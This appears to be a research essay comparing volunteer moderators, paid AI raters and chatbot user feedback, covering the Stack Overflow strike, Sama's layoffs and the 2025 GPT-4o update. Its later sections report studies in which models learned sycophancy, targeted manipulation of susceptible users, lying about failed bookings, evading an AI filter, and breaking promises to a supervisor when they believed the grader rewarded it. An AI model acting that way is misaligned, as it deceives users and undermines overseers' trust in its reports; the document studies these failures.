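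| Action | Times a day | Whether other members can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a comment | 1,477 | Easily |
| Approving a post | 1,159 | No |
| Approving a comment | 1,017 | No |
| Removing a post | 821 | With some effort |
| Editing a label | 796 | With some effort |
| Marking a comment as official | 450 | Easily |
| Dismissing a report | 334 | No |
| Pinning a post or comment | 235 | Easily |
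| Banning or unbanning someone | 220 | No |

Human moderators approved almost as many posts and comments as they removed. About 40% of the human actions that Li and colleagues list were practically invisible to other members. The counts don't show how long each action took, and a ban may need far more thought than an approval. The sample is also uneven, because 84 of the communities already published their logs but only 42 of 400 others agreed to share theirs.

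On Stack Exchange, members with enough reputation share these tasks with the elected moderators, so the mix is probably different. Much of the work there is also unpaid and unseen.

### Why volunteers leave

*Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, a survey led by Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez of the University of Michigan, covered volunteers on Reddit and in Facebook groups. It linked psychological distress to struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and lack of time. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), lack of time and struggles with other moderators were the two main reasons for quitting. Better software for finding abusive posts could save time, but it wouldn't resolve conflicts between moderators. Such a survey can't show whether the distress or the conflict came first, because someone who is already exhausted may also find colleagues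 harder to get along with.

Studies of other platforms report similar strain. *The Moderator Experience*, by IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, says that one in five moderators in an earlier survey reported burnout. In *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), teenagers who moderated communities on the chat service Discord most often mentioned the difficulty of balancing moderation with the rest of their lives. Many expected to stop when they went to college or found a full-time job. One feared that paid moderators would punish innocent people to meet a quota.

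Even where burnout is common, a site can run short of moderators mainly because too few new ones join. Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026) studied administrators, Wikipedia's equivalent of moderators, in *Fueling Volunteer Growth*. Of the 21 Wikipedias with the most active administrators, 14 had fewer than in 2018. Departures stayed fairly steady, but on 10 of those 14, too few new administrators joined to replace those who left. Eligible editors who didn't want the job mostly said that they preferred editing (66%) or that the work took too much time (55%).

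Asikin-Garmager and colleagues also surveyed 805 current administrators. Almost all had experienced conflict with other people on the site, but 87% had rarely or never considered quitting. The 87% figure is weak evidence against burnout on its own, because people who burned out may already have left. If 10% of administrators burned out each year and each quit within a month of first considering it, a survey on any one day would find fewer than 1% of administrators between first considering quitting and leaving.

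The records of departures don't have this problem, but they don't include reasons. Seven former administrators described changes in their lives, conflict, and burnout from feeling that they ought to do more. Former administrators who had left Wikipedia entirely did not reply to the researchers, who work for the foundation that hosts it.

In *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, Gilbert (2020) studied r/AskHistorians, a Reddit community where members ask questions about history. Gilbert heard from nine moderators, three former moderators and ten other members. In April 2017 the community had 35 moderators for nearly 594,000 subscribers. Its rules require detailed answers and ban jokes, so moderators remove a lot of content.

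One question about wartime photographs received 15,023 upvotes, and moderators removed most of the replies. Readers could see that comments were gone but could not read them, and many took such removals for censorship. Removing a bad answer also hides the evidence of why moderators removed it. Moderators described abuse that ranged from name-calling to death threats. Gilbert had subscribed to the community for almost five years and preferred strict moderation, so she may have been more sympathetic to the moderators than a typical reader.

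### The removal of Monica Cellio

The disputes on Stack Exchange were more about the company that runs the sites than about members' behaviour. Wu and colleagues studied them using 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and 14 interviews with current and former users, moderators and staff. Many people traced the breakdown to 2019.

On 27 September that year, the company removed Monica Cellio, a well-known volunteer, from her moderator positions. Wu and colleagues report that it gave no warning and that its reasons were unclear. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (jlericson, 2023) lists what followed. On 1 October an employee claimed in emails to a reporter that Cellio had violated the code of conduct. Five days later the company's chief technology officer apologised, and moderators sent two open letters, one of them about the concerns of LGBTQ+ members.

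Several moderators resigned in protest, and some contributors started moving to Codidact, a similar site run by a non-profit. Codidact remained small, and some members used both sites for years. One interviewee told Wu and colleagues that "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Members who left gave up the audience and the archive, which made leaving hard even for those who had lost trust in the company.

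### The ban on AI-written answers and the 2023 strike

After ChatGPT's release, moderators noticed a sudden rise in poor answers, many from newcomers who seemed to be pasting in its output to gain reputation. Stack Overflow announced a temporary ban on ChatGPT-generated answers in December 2022. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Galway study, reports that the announcement received a net 5,249 upvotes, the highest score in the policy forum's history.

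On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for suspected use of AI. It published a policy the next day, but moderators said it conflicted with the private instructions. IT Brew (2023) reported that the public policy required a "very strict standard of evidence" before a suspension. The company argued that moderators' intuition was inadequate and that detection software was demonstrably inaccurate. Moderators also thought the company was blaming them for driving away newcomers.

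The company had good reason to worry about false accusations. Its staff said detectors might wrongly flag as many as 30% of human answers. Suppose a detector flags 30% of human answers and 90% of AI answers, and one answer in ten is written by AI. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 90 written by AI and 270 written by people, so three-quarters of the flagged answers would be human.

Moderators replied that they relied mainly on their own rules of thumb, not on detectors. Settling that argument would require knowing how often those rules were wrong. The harm also depends on the kind of mistake, because a wrongful suspension hurts one contributor, while a wrong answer left up can mislead every later reader.

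Moderators began organising on a private Discord channel and announced a strike on 5 June. In their letter, which Gizmodo quotes, they accused the company of "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content". They also complained that the company had paused publication of the archive of posts, which researchers had used to build training data, and planned to charge for automated access.

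The two sides described the size of the strike differently. Scholtz and colleagues counted 125 moderators among the letter's signatories, while the company said that 11% of moderators across the network had stopped some of their activities. Both figures may be right, because signing a letter is not the same as stopping work. A network-wide percentage is also a poor measure of disruption. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could manage for five days without moderation, but Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately.

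Scholtz and colleagues found a dip in the number of questions closed during the strike. People were also asking fewer questions by then, so the share of questions closed would be a better measure. A moderator's screenshot does show a large backlog of flagged posts.

The strike ended in August with an agreement that gave the community a larger role in decisions. Some people still distrusted the company and contributed less afterwards. Wu and colleagues conclude that AI set off the strike but that years of unilateral decisions made it possible. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have led to a strike in 2015.

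That is a plausible reading, but it depends on the participants' memories. The interviews began a year after the strike, and the researchers recruited partly through a Discord server moderators had created during it. Only 14 of the 195 people they contacted took part, and those with the strongest grievances may have been the most willing to talk. The messages from 2023 are better evidence that the older grievances mattered, since people were already discussing Cellio's removal then.

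### Protests after the agreement with OpenAI

In May 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to supply its content to OpenAI and to use OpenAI's models in its own products. It said that ChatGPT would show "trusted, attributed, [and] accurate" answers from the site, and that companies buying its data had to commit to crediting contributors. In 2023 its chief executive had written that the company wanted AI models to reward contributors.

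Some contributors responded by deleting their answers or replacing them with gibberish. Others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in moderators restoring earlier versions of posts around this time. The site keeps each post's history, so moderators could undo much of the damage.

The researchers followed reactions to four announcements on the policy forum between April 2023 and July 2025.

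| Announcement | Views | Net score | Score as a share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 | 0.9% |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 | 1.8% |
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 | 1.9% |

The two partnerships drew about twice as much net disapproval per view as the other two announcements. Scholtz and colleagues used 81 of the 328 replies and related posts, all 81 by members with more than 1,000 reputation points. They identified five grievances: attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. Reactions were 98% negative on attribution and 99% on compensation.

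Those percentages describe people who chose to respond to unpopular announcements, not contributors in general. Most viewers didn't vote, and many lacked the reputation needed to downvote. The researchers say their approach can't show what caused changes across the whole site.

Attribution is also a technical problem. The site's licence lets anyone reuse an answer if they credit its writer. A chatbot that looks up a Stack Overflow answer can link to it, but training blends the influence of many thousands of answers into the same set of numbers, and the model usually can't identify whose answer shaped a sentence. The company's promise of credit was therefore realistic for answers that ChatGPT looks up, but much less so for training.

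Not everyone objected to the company making money. One former community manager told Wu and colleagues that many people accepted commercial use but saw any restriction on free access for researchers as a violation of the site's principles.

### Time limits, training and pay for raters

Paid raters report some similar frustrations, along with others that volunteers don't have. In 2025 a union of workers at Google's parent company (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Data workers include raters as well as people who label or write other material for AI systems. In the resulting report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with estimated completion times said the estimates were often too short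 for accurate work. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem.

Careful raters can earn less when the time estimate for a task is too short. Suppose a rater's hourly rate is $15, the median in the survey, but the client pays only for the estimated time. If the estimate is three minutes and careful reading takes four, a careful rater earns $11.25 an hour, while one who skims and finishes in three minutes earns the full $15.

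Unpaid waiting also lowers workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. At $15 an hour, someone with the median 29 paid hours earns $435 a week. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce their pay to about $11.75 for each hour at the computer.

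About half of the workers (52%) believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The second belief is reasonable for raters, since AI judges already do much of their work. Raters with this fear may still work as carefully as others if they need the income and have no better option.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European study in which about 8% of data workers depended entirely on that work, and these workers suffered most from poor conditions. Some of the 137 people the researchers interviewed said that algorithms decided whether they received a task and sometimes what it paid, and that it was often unclear how.

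### Distressing material and lost contracts

The best-documented disputes about distressing material involve Sama, a contractor with operations in Kenya. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes 2023 reporting by *Time* that Sama paid workers as little as $1.32 an hour to review passages about murder, rape and child sexual abuse. Their labels helped ChatGPT detect and filter such text. These workers labelled harmful material rather than choosing the better of two answers, but raters who judge a model's safety may also encounter disturbing text.

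Thirty former content moderators have sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings over alleged trauma and exploitation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One moderator accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing those who didn't comply. The allegations concern work on social media posts, not chatbot answers.

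Sama described its effect on workers more favourably. According to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Sama said that workers' incomes had risen fourfold after four years, and that it wanted people to move on within two. Anyone who did so would have spent at least the last two of those four years elsewhere, so the figure doesn't show how much of the rise was due to Sama. A comparison with similar people who never worked there would be more informative.

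In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta. The company said it had tried to keep the work and had issued redundancy notices as Kenyan employment law requires (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November it was liquidating, and it cited lawsuits in a letter to creditors (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

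A feedback pipeline can lose many experienced workers at once even if none of them wants to leave. If a client moves its work to a new contractor in the same week, its labels may change for reasons unrelated to the model. Having the new workers repeat some old comparisons would reveal this.

### Which complaints the two groups share

Both groups complain about unclear rules. Stack Exchange moderators received two conflicting versions of the AI policy, and data workers describe metrics they don't understand. Unwritten rules can be as burdensome. About half of the surveyed Wikipedia administrators found it somewhat or very difficult to meet the unofficial requirements for the role, while 69% said the official ones were not very difficult to meet.

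Volunteer moderators and paid raters have little say over changes, and other people see little of their work. On Reddit, approving a post leaves almost no trace. Similarly, a client who sees only finished labels can miss the time raters spend waiting and training. If the client sets time estimates from those labels alone, it may not notice how much unpaid work they required.

Volunteers' and paid raters' reasons for leaving are less alike. The volunteers in these studies left because of conflict with colleagues, lack of time or exhaustion. Raters who work alone have fewer colleagues to fall out with, and may stay in a bad job because they need the money. Many departures at Sama followed a client's decision, so supporting individual workers would not have prevented them.

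The two groups also have different ways to object. Stack Exchange members could criticise the company on its own forum, and the strikers had skills and privileges that it couldn't replace quickly. According to the union report, nondisclosure agreements make it risky for data workers to speak out. A lack of public complaints from raters is therefore poor evidence that they are satisfied.

### Whether poor conditions lead to worse labels

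*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that clients' practices undermine the quality of data. The union report similarly argues that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems, but its survey covered working conditions and did not compare the accuracy of workers' labels. Workers who say they lack time for accurate work can reliably describe the pressure, but they may misjudge how many mistakes it causes.

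The Setswana labelling project by Abdulmumin and colleagues comes closer because it measured the labels themselves, but it couldn't separate deadline pressure from other possible causes of the students' falling agreement.

A contractor could test time limits by assigning them at random and comparing accuracy on check questions, including close calls that a rater can't judge at a glance.

Surveys that people choose to answer can also exaggerate how common a problem is. On the recruitment page for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA said that participation was voluntary and that the results would help organisations "build worker power". People with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 workers think their time limits are too short, and that 5% of them answer the survey, compared with 1% of everyone else. The survey would receive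 100 answers from people with the complaint and 80 from people without it, so 56% of respondents would have the complaint, compared with 20% of all workers.

The same bias would not explain away the finding about training. If workers with that complaint were five times as likely to respond, a result of 87% would still imply a true figure of about 57%. A much stronger bias could reduce it further, and only a random sample of raters would settle the matter. No such sample is needed to show that a practice exists. A few workers with matching pay records could prove that a contractor didn't pay them for time spent waiting, though not how many others it treated the same way.

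## User feedback in deployed chatbots

As in a voluntary survey, users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply may differ from those who don't. A company can't choose which users respond or train them to judge answers, as it can with paid raters. But users ask about their own problems, and some of them find out whether the answer worked.

### The signals and how companies use them

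| Signal | What it records | How it can enter training |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | One person's reaction to one answer | A reward model learns to predict the reaction |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the person preferred | The choice becomes a preference label |
| Regenerated answer | A request for another attempt | The first answer counts as the worse of the two |
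| Follow-up message | A correction, complaint or thanks | A model rewrites the answer, and training favours the new version |
| Length of use | Messages sent or minutes spent | A reward model learns to predict whether the person will continue |
| Return visits | Whether the person came back | A reward model learns to predict the return |

Clicks and choices are deliberate feedback, but ordinary use of the product is harder to interpret. Someone who sends 20 messages may be enjoying the conversation or still trying to get a usable answer. A person may also regenerate a good slogan just to see another.

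User feedback can influence a chatbot even if it is never used in training. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in these tests.

OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. People who have opted out can still click thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI says that this feedback includes the entire conversation. They therefore contribute only the conversations that prompted them to click.

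Meta tried several user signals for its social chatbots, including hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. *CharacterFlywheel* describes these signals as noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta used the preferences of trained annotators as its main reward. It kept only two user signals, continued conversation and thumbs up, and used them to select answers for training.

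### A private version of the accepted answer

Like the accepted answer on Stack Overflow, a thumbs up records one asker's satisfaction. But a chatbot user often sees only one answer and may click before trying it.

When an asker accepts a wrong answer on a public site, other people can vote it down, explain the error or post a better answer. Nobody else normally sees a private chat, so if a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol and the person clicks thumbs up, no later reader will notice the mistake.

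Private ratings do have one advantage: like raters who work alone, chatbot users can't copy each other's mistakes.

### Who responds

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns little about what makes a good answer to a tax question.

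Differences in who clicks can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose 0.5% of satisfied users click thumbs up and 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. The table shows what happens over 10,000 answers if a new model either satisfies more people or only has a warmer tone that makes satisfied users twice as likely to click.

| Model | Satisfied users | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs that are up |
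|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,000 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Better answers | 9,000 | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Same quality, warmer tone | 8,000 | 80 | 80 | 50% |

The warmer model looks almost as great an improvement as the better one, although it satisfies no more people than the original.

Follow-up messages are much more common than hearts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations: WildChat, which contains everyday requests, and LMSYS, where people were mostly testing models. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

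Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and users tended to praise models for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many praised answers responded to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that led to praise were the clearest and most demanding. Training on praise could therefore teach a model different things depending on which collection was used.

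Companies need software to find feedback in so many conversations. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this, it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Newer work looks more promising. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 cases of feedback from real conversations, after removing ambiguous ones, and reports little noise in a sample of 100 cases. Removing ambiguous cases makes the labels cleaner but leaves out users whose reactions are hard to read.

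### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

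The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines many reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased flattery in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

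Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Frank answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.4 |
| 70% | 30% | +0.1 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.2 |

If two changes each move ten percentage points of weight to thumbs ratings, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

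It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs was. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs as one of the signals the company used to teach its models. Its second account, published on 2 May, called the thumbs reward an addition. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who understood this to be the first reward based on thumbs and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Both of OpenAI's accounts could be right if the company had previously used thumbs another way, such as to select examples, but it did not explain.

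### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

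The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward, and a less independent one than the expert testers, because they relied partly on the same signal. If users click thumbs up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will become more flattering and then do well in a test that counts them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would allow problems with a model's behaviour or personality to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try new models early. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

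The incident shows that a leading company could release a noticeably more flattering model even though its users' ratings were favourable. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The company could have found out by training the same model with and without that reward. One incident also can't show how often this happens, since a milder change might have gone unnoticed.

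### Three versions of Meta's assistant

Han and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack, training three versions of the same model that differed only in the weight of predicted hearts in the reward. The rest of the reward came from separate models of helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
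|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, so the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye when the conversation wasn't over. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

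The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms because hearts are so rare. It amounts to about 280 more hearts per million answers, while the number of answers containing "bye" rose by about 21,000 per million.

Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But the model sometimes gave low scores to good answers, in particular justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to those. Removing such cases from the training data with a safety filter helped only slightly, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward.

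Reward models can also mislead when they predict annotators' preferences. For one release described in *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model built from user conversations scored the new version higher than the old one in 70.7% of comparisons. One built from internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Usage among active users fell by 2.9% in the live test. Meta now aims to keep such win rates below 65%, because a higher rate may mean the new version is exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

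### Return visits can also reward agreement

Return visits seem a better guide to long-term satisfaction than a click made seconds after an answer. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of thumbs up on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same difference in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds. People who already like a product are more likely both to click and to come back, so these results don't mean that earning more hearts makes people return.

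It is also hard to tell which of many replies brought someone back days later. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied this problem at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including insight, complaints, agreement and return visits. They then used different mixtures of these predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations.

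Choosing replies using a mixture of 26 signals raised expected return visits more than twice as much as choosing them only for predicted return visits. Choosing them only for user agreement achieved 95% of the mixture's gain. A company that replaced thumbs ratings with return visits as its measure could therefore still find that agreeable answers score well.

Some other results would also have been easy to misread. Rewarding a good relationship with the chatbot reduced signs of distress, but people also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages, by contrast, drew out more distress and rumination.

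The mixture of 26 signals avoided these problems in simulation, and a model trained on it increased return visits in a live test. The company has a commercial interest in return visits. It argues that people must come back before a mental health product can help them, and it cites evidence that heavier users of Ash improved more. But people who are improving may be more willing to continue.

Slingshot AI also uses next-day return visits as its main measure when choosing Ash's system prompt. According to *SAGE* (2026), the company first rejects any version that does worse on tests for safety or flattery. This order would prevent good user numbers from outweighing a safety or flattery problem, as long as the tests can detect it.

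### Training on simulated users

Unlike someone who writes for a public site, a chatbot can also learn about the person who will judge its answer and adjust to them without other readers objecting. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a model would learn to do this.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other AI models to simulate users. After each round of conversations, training made answers with positive feedback more likely and answers with negative feedback less likely. The training method, KTO, works with ratings of individual answers and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

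| Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

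In the first version of the experiment, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. For the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then reduced the share of such users to 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving the others appropriate advice.

Average ratings would barely reveal a model that gives harmful answers only to susceptible users. Suppose these users approve of 90% of harmful answers and 30% of responsible ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 80%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is always responsible gets 79.0% approval. The model that targets susceptible users gets 80.2%, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

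Safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which the judge was less likely to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no deterioration, probably because they didn't include the situations where the model had learned to misbehave.

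The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm when some users reward it, but not how many real users would. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harmful answers, and they called the setup for risky choices unrealistic. They also gave the susceptible users traits such as gullibility, which made them easier to identify, although the result held when they removed that cue. Testing such models on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

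Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, such as a preference for answers that agree with them. Raters who hold their own conversations with a model are an exception, because their messages contain clues about them.

### When a model acts on what it thinks earns reward

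Unlike a site member who writes for votes, a model can learn to flatter people without knowing that flattery earns approval. But some models may now act on beliefs about what earns reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The study used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training.

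The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one test, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
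|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the last column subtracts the second rate's log-odds from the first's. The main comparisons use this measure because percentages can't change much once they approach 0 or 100.

Another test covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, that gap should have grown too.

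Similarly, Stack Overflow members largely stopped editing once edits no longer earned them points. In both cases, changing the reward, or beliefs about it, revealed part of what drove the behaviour. The model's late-stage promises were also unreliable once it believed the grader preferred a finished task.

The comparison with a vote-seeking answerer is limited because the grader in these documents was a program that scored code, while a crowd of voters has varied tastes and may respond to tone or length. The experiment also treated users and the grader as opponents, and it did not find that the model became much more likely to try to please users. A closer test would take a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and give it documents about which answers users click on. The results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The rise was smaller and less certain on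 some of those tasks. Safety training might also have changed the result.

### What users know about their own needs

User feedback still contains information that is hard to get elsewhere. Paid raters seldom know whether a command fixed someone's computer or a letter had the right tone for its recipient, but the user may. Users also ask real questions, and they ask enough of them to make up for the low response rate. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a chatbot that sends five billion messages a week would receive five million hearts.

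Written corrections are especially useful because they can explain what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two AI models revise answers with and without the user's comment. In one experiment, they introduced errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, so they knew what needed fixing. A second experiment used 1,000 cases of real feedback.

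| Answers and model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Deliberate errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. It agreed well with human checkers on the deliberate errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real feedback (0.24), so the results in the last two rows are less certain. The results on real cases are also biased toward revisions made with feedback, because the judge checked whether each revision did what the user had asked.

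Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated the value of feedback because their AI judges compared answers without being given the user's comment. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, such a judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Liu and colleagues had found something similar in the LMSYS conversations, where their reward model preferred answers based on feedback to freshly written ones 19% of the time when it wasn't given the feedback and 48% when it was.

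Not every correction should change the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. That comment is useful for this user but doesn't mean that all pasta recipes should be vegan. An AI model classed 48% of the real feedback as relevant to anyone asking the same question, and a human who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 86% of them.

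A company could test these revisions better by showing both versions to the people who complained, without saying which one used their comment. It could also ask them again after they had tried the advice, because they would know more by then.
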